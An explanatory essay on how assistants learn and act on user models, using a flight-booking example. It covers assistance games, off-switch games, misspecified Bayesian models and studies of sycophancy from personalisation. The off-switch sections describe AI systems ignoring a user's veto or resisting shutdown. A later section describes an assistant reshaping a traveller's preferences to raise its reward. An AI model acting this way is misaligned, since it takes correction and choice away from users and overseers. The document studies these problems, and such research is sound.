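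The context model and the drift model make different predictions about the next trip that the employer pays for. Suppose the context model gives a 90% probability to a nonstop booking and the drift model gives 20%. If the traveller books nonstop, the odds shift by a factor of 4.5 in favour of the context model. If the employer never pays again, the bookings won't show which model is right, but the assistant won't need to know. However, if the assistant overwrites the old weights too soon, it will book the wrong flight when the old situation returns. Asking "Is this just for this trip?" would usually be better than waiting for the evidence.

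Contexts can also be much narrower than a type of trip. In an example from Xuan and colleagues, someone cooking may welcome a reminder while washing their hands but reject the same reminder while cutting ingredients. If an assistant recorded the context only as "cooking", the person's preferences would appear inconsistent.

Few public datasets let researchers test any of this. Xuan and colleagues compared existing resources, including PrefEval, which tests whether language models follow a user's preferences, and two other personalisation datasets, LaMP and PersonaLens. All three have varied users and explicit preferences, but none follows one person's preferences over time. A good score on these datasets can show that an assistant uses what it knows about someone, but not that it notices when that knowledge is out of date.

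### Choosing only from what was shown

A history also depends on which options the user was shown. Suppose an assistant infers that a traveller is loyal to JetBlue and shows them only JetBlue flights, and the traveller books 20 of them. A loyal traveller and an indifferent one would have made the same bookings, so the bookings provide no evidence about the traveller's airline preference.

The assistant can account for how its shortlists affected the traveller's choices only if the log includes the rejected options. If the log records only bookings, the assistant has to assume what else was available. Suppose it assumes a normal mix of airlines, from which a loyal traveller would pick JetBlue 90% of the time and an indifferent one 50%. Each JetBlue booking then multiplies the odds of loyalty by 1.8, and 20 such bookings multiply them by about 127,000. The assistant becomes almost certain of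 a belief that its own shortlists created, and has even less reason to show other airlines. This can happen even if the traveller's preferences never change. The assistant might also change those preferences, which is a separate problem.

The assistant can fix this by recording every list the user sees and occasionally including an option that the current user model doesn't favour. If one shortlist in ten includes a competitive flight on another airline, 50 bookings will provide five real tests of a traveller's loyalty to JetBlue. Each test takes up one place on a shortlist. If the traveller chooses JetBlue all five times, the odds that they are loyal rise by a factor of about 19.

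The same problem affects the population data from which assistants learn their priors. In PRISM, participants wrote their own requests, so no two people judged the same pair of answers. Suppose Ann asks about tax and prefers short answers, while Ben asks for stories and prefers long ones. Their choices may differ because their tastes differ or because their requests do, and more data of the same kind from other people may not separate the two explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the learning problem as ill-posed without overlapping judgements, so they supplemented PRISM with choices generated by a language model. This provided the overlap but made the learned functions depend partly on the model's predictions of what each person would like. Asking a few hundred people to judge the same set of answers would cost more, but it would provide a prior based on their own choices.

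## Acting on a user model that may be wrong

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can ask a question or act on its best guess. It can also hedge by picking an option that would suit the user fairly well under several possible sets of preferences, as when it proposed JetBlue to a traveller who probably preferred Delta. It can also keep the choice open for longer, or make a proposal and let the user decide.

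A refundable ticket lets the traveller change flights later. For users A and B, the right flight had a utility of −0.6 and the wrong one −0.9. Suppose a refundable ticket lowers utility by 0.05, and the traveller will notice a wrong flight and swap it for the right one. The refundable ticket is then worth buying if the chance of a wrong booking is more than one in six (0.05/0.3). An assistant that is 95% sure of user B should buy the ordinary ticket, provided the 95% is accurate.

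### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats helping someone as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on their actions and on θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over it and learns about it from the human's actions. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

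Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game she has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and suppose θ is 0.52. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with a uniform prior would learn only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

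Users who know that an assistant is learning may therefore choose differently from users who don't, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant that ignores this learns less from a user's choice. Suppose the assistant thinks a user is equally likely to be a traveller who accepts only the JetBlue nonstop or one who is equally happy with any of three nonstops, including JetBlue's. If the flexible traveller picks among the three at random, a JetBlue booking raises the first traveller's probability to only 75%, even if neither makes mistakes. If the flexible traveller instead deliberately picks another airline to show flexibility, and the assistant expects this, a JetBlue booking is much stronger evidence that the user accepts only JetBlue.

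The paper also proves that the robot needs nothing from the history except its current beliefs about θ, provided both players follow the best joint strategy. This is a good argument for storing a posterior, but it assumes that the user's real θ is among the possible values and never changes.

### Why an uncertain assistant lets the user overrule it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same framework to analyse when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

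Suppose an assistant is considering moving a traveller to an earlier flight. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would raise her utility by 1 and a 30% chance that it would lower it by 1.5. Changing the flight without asking has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If the assistant proposes the change and she always decides correctly, the expected utility is 0.7, because she accepts the good changes and rejects the bad ones. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.45 more than acting alone. In general, the gain from deferring to someone who never makes mistakes is

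$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

where *U* is the utility of the plan. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the plan could be either good or bad for the user. It is the expected value of information again, with the user's veto as the answer.

The result assumes that the assistant is uncertain and that the user decides well. The table varies both assumptions and keeps the gains and losses the same. The last column assumes that the user is as likely to accept a bad change as to reject a good one.

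| Assistant's probability that the change is good | Gain from deferring to a user who never errs | User error rate above which the assistant does better by acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.075 | 7% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

An assistant that is certain has nothing to gain from the user's veto, and any chance of a mistaken veto is a reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a user whose mistakes follow a softmax rule, and a normal belief about *U* with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

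$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{slope}]-|\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

The slope measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with *U*. The first term is large when the assistant is uncertain and the user's decisions depend on what is good for them. The second term is the loss that overrides would cause if they happened at random.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, so a designer can't simply make the assistant as uncertain as possible. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

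Later papers relax the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies people with limited rationality and concludes that the AI will still leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. It also accounts for the utility lost by communicating. In the flight example, if reading a proposal lowers the traveller's utility by 0.1, the 70% assistant should still propose the change, but the 95% assistant should make it without asking.

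In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the assistant and the person can know different things, and the assistant's incentive to defer can then fail even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the assistant may have seen a strike notice that the traveller hasn't. She would reject the earlier flight because she thinks her own is running. If the assistant can't tell her in time, it serves her better by ignoring her veto. But an assistant that was wrong about the strike would reason in the same way.

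### When the user model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the incentive to defer disappears when it is most needed. People want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake, but the off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct.

In his example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 for half of users and −50 for the other half. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 or 54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because even 2 is more than the safe action's 1. The result is −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average over all cases by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so nothing the person does can make the system worth using.

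An off switch that the system can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code shutdown, the person can recommend the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But this fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown, but too large a reward makes even a working system shut down, and if the reward exactly compensates the system, any small advantage can lead it to avoid the switch.

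*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary instructions. If the user sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the user is correct, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers does better on average than one that always obeys. But a robot whose model lacks some of the user's preference dimensions obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys.

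One reason is that the robot's model can rule out sensible instructions. Suppose a traveller can take a cheap, short flight, a medium one, or an expensive, long one, with price and duration rising in equal steps. The traveller asks for the medium flight because of its airline, which the assistant's model leaves out. As with the middle targets in the mini-golf experiment, no weights on price and duration can make that flight the single best choice, so an assistant that always acts on its estimated weights will never book it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, adding irrelevant dimensions instead made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that obeyed blindly.

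These objections don't disprove the theorem, but they limit what it can guarantee. Milli and colleagues respond by favouring obedience and including more dimensions than seem necessary. Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown even when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the system has no incentive to remove. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* attaches a shutdown instruction to every option and requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about outcomes don't affect each other.

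Carey's proposal is easy to apply to a booking assistant. The payment system can refuse any purchase that the user hasn't approved. The user has to tap once to approve each booking, but this safeguard works even if every probability in the user model is wrong. It protects users less well if they approve proposals without reading them.

### Confidence in the wrong explanation

A user model can be confident and wrong, as in the cello example, and a simpler case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a traveller always picks her favourite airline, but the assistant models her preferences using only price. It starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that she likes cheap flights (a weight of −1) and that she likes expensive ones (a weight of 1). She then makes ten choices, each between two flights whose prices differ by 0.3. Her airline is the more expensive one in eight of them.

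With β = 4, each time she chooses the expensive flight, the odds that she likes expensive flights are multiplied by e^1.2, or 3.3. Each time she chooses the cheap one, they are divided by the same number. After ten choices the odds are e^7.2, about 1,340 to 1. On a route where her airline is cheaper, the assistant will confidently book the more expensive rival airline.

More data makes this worse. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives the general result: when no hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth, which can still be far from it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

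$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta)=\sum_o P_{\text{true}}(o)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{true}}(o)}{P(o\mid\theta)}$$

If she keeps choosing the expensive flight 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.003 for "likes expensive flights" and 0.723 for "likes cheap flights". Each choice therefore raises the log odds of "likes expensive flights" over "likes cheap flights" by the difference, 0.72, on average.

The assistant can become overconfident even if her airline is the cheaper one half the time. The two hypotheses are then equally bad, so the odds between them depend on chance. In 100 choices, a typical imbalance is 55 to 45, which is enough to give odds of e^12, or about 163,000 to 1, in favour of one of the two false hypotheses.

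Designers can't rely on a wider error bar to show that a user model is wrong. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), the posterior of a misspecified model usually still narrows to a bell curve as data accumulates, but its width no longer indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from the best available value.

### Catching the mistake

The airline example is small enough to try the main remedies on. All the results below are for the same ten choices.

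| Change to the model | Belief after ten choices |
|---|---|
| None (β = 4) | 1,340 to 1 that she likes expensive flights |
| β reduced to 1 | 6 to 1 that she likes expensive flights |
| A third, equally likely hypothesis that she chooses at random | 87% that she likes expensive flights, 13% that she chooses at random |
| β set to the value that best fits her choices (4.6) | 4,096 to 1 that she likes expensive flights |
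| A hypothesis that she prefers her airline (weight 1, β = 4) | 128 to 1 in favour of this over liking expensive flights |

A lower β only delays the error, though the delay gives the user more time to object. At β = 1, the odds reach 1,340 to 1 again after 40 choices in the same proportions. Statisticians get a similar effect by raising the likelihood to a power below one, which makes every observation count for less. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) presents a method for choosing this power from the data. Three of the method's four versions consistently beat standard Bayesian inference when the model was misspecified. This supports learning slowly, but the evidence comes from regression, not user models.

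The random-choice hypothesis is meant to take over when no other hypothesis fits. It fails to do so here because "likes expensive flights" predicts her choices better than chance, and the gap widens as she makes more choices.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the program infer β along with the weights. If no weights explain what a person does, the person's behaviour looks random under all of them, and the estimate of β falls. At β = 0, choices carry no information, so the posterior on θ stays at the prior. Scaling up the weights has the same effect as raising β, so the method fixes the overall size of the weights.

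They illustrate it with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot's model includes three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a demonstration that kept the cup close to the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β. A noisier demonstration by a real person led to the right weights and a somewhat lower β. A third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the features. The robot then gave almost equal probability to all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

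The same method would work for the traveller if her airline were the more expensive one in five of ten choices, because the best-fitting β would be 0 and the assistant would learn nothing false about price. But with eight of ten, price explains her choices so well that the best-fitting β is higher than the one the designer assumed. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that the robot would need much more, and more varied, input to detect that no single hypothesis explains all of it.

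Milli and colleagues' test has the same weakness. Their robot obeys its first ten instructions and checks how often a model fitted to a single instruction would have followed that instruction. If the share is well below 100%, the robot assumes that it is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. In the airline example, a preference for either cheap or expensive flights can explain any single choice, so the assistant would score 100%.

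Carey describes a problem that more varied choices wouldn't solve. Suppose an assistant records tickets with and without a checked bag as the same option. It could predict the traveller's flight correctly every time and still always buy the ticket without a bag.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that detects a misfit could stop and ask, or in some settings ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys instead. For a personal assistant, obeying without learning seems best. It can book the flight the user asked for without changing the weights in its user model, since it can understand an instruction without knowing the reason for it.

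The user can often correct the model more easily than any statistical test can. If the assistant shows her the inference "prefers expensive flights", as Wojtowicz and colleagues display theirs, she will probably say that she just likes her airline. This works only if the assistant can add a dimension to the model. If she can delete the inference about price but the assistant has nowhere to record the airline, it will start learning the same mistake from her next booking.

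### When the assistant can change what people want

All these remedies assume that the user's preferences do not change while the assistant learns them. If the assistant can influence those preferences, it can also succeed by making the user easier to satisfy.

Suppose a traveller loves small hotels, and the assistant can find one that suits her on six trips out of ten. Each suitable hotel is worth 1 and the others 0, so ten trips are worth 6. The assistant could instead keep booking a chain that is available everywhere. She would value the first two stays at only 0.3 each, but then get used to the chain and value the other eight at 0.95 each. The total is 8.2 if each stay is scored by her preferences at the time. An assistant rewarded for her satisfaction therefore does better by changing her taste. Rewarding it for accurate predictions as well would add to this incentive, because someone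 who always wants the same chain is very predictable.

Ten nights in the chain are worth 3 by her original preferences, so judging every trip by those preferences would remove the incentive. But the assistant would then keep booking small hotels even if she came to prefer something else on her own. Judging by her final preferences would give the manipulation an even higher value, 9.5.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem formally by extending the standard model of sequential decisions. In the extended model, θ can change, partly because of what the AI system does, and the same event can have a different value under each θ. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward AI systems for influencing users in questionable ways. It also compares eight natural definitions of acting in the user's interest and finds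 that they all either can permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

A veto gives little protection here, because by the third trip the traveller likes the chain and approves the booking. Counting only the current trip would help in this example, since the first chain booking is worth 0.3 and a small hotel 0.6 on average. But as the preferred-seat example showed, an assistant that ignores future trips asks too few questions. A designer could let the assistant count future trips when it chooses questions but not when it chooses hotels, though questions can shape preferences too.

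### Personalisation and flattery

Agreeing with people is an easy way to satisfy them, and a user model gives an assistant more to agree with. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured this sycophancy with 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five language models ten requests for advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

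The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile extracted from those conversations. The changes are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
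| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so part of the effect isn't personalisation. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

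The study used only ten scenarios. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a design that could separate these causes. It compares a model's agreement when the model is given no description of the user, the right description, or a description of a very different person. If the wrong description raised agreement as much as the right one, the model would be responding to the presence of a description rather than its content.

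Other results suggest that personalisation changes tone more consistently than judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models. On moral dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, seven used significantly more emotionally validating language when personalised, but personalisation had no systematic effect on how the models assigned blame. On open-ended requests for advice, six became more validating, yet the models accepted the user's framing less often. This conflicts with the large increases that Jain and colleagues found for some models. The two studies personalised and scored the replies differently, so neither settles how often a personalised assistant will excuse bad behaviour.

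An assistant with a memory can also flatter users by agreeing with false claims about the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalisation, tests whether assistants accept false facts, exaggerated value claims and memories that they never stored. Accepting a false memory can distort a user model because the assistant then counts it as evidence about the user. If a traveller says "as I told you, I never fly before ten" and the assistant has no such record, it should treat the remark as new evidence about departure times, not as confirmation of something it already knew.

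Jain and colleagues also measured whether models adopt a user's political perspective. Students rated explanations of ten policy topics, which models wrote with and without the students' past conversations as context. Context alone made no significant difference, but when a model had accurately inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved closer to that student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

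The same experiment shows a risk to privacy. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 guessed students' political views from their chatbot conversations about everyday tasks, such as coursework, writing and practical advice. By the students' own ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The students had agreed to take part in a study, but most users of an assistant haven't agreed to have their politics inferred from requests for help with an essay. Even if a designer leaves politics out of the user model, a language model that rereads the conversations can still infer a user's views and adjust its answers accordingly.
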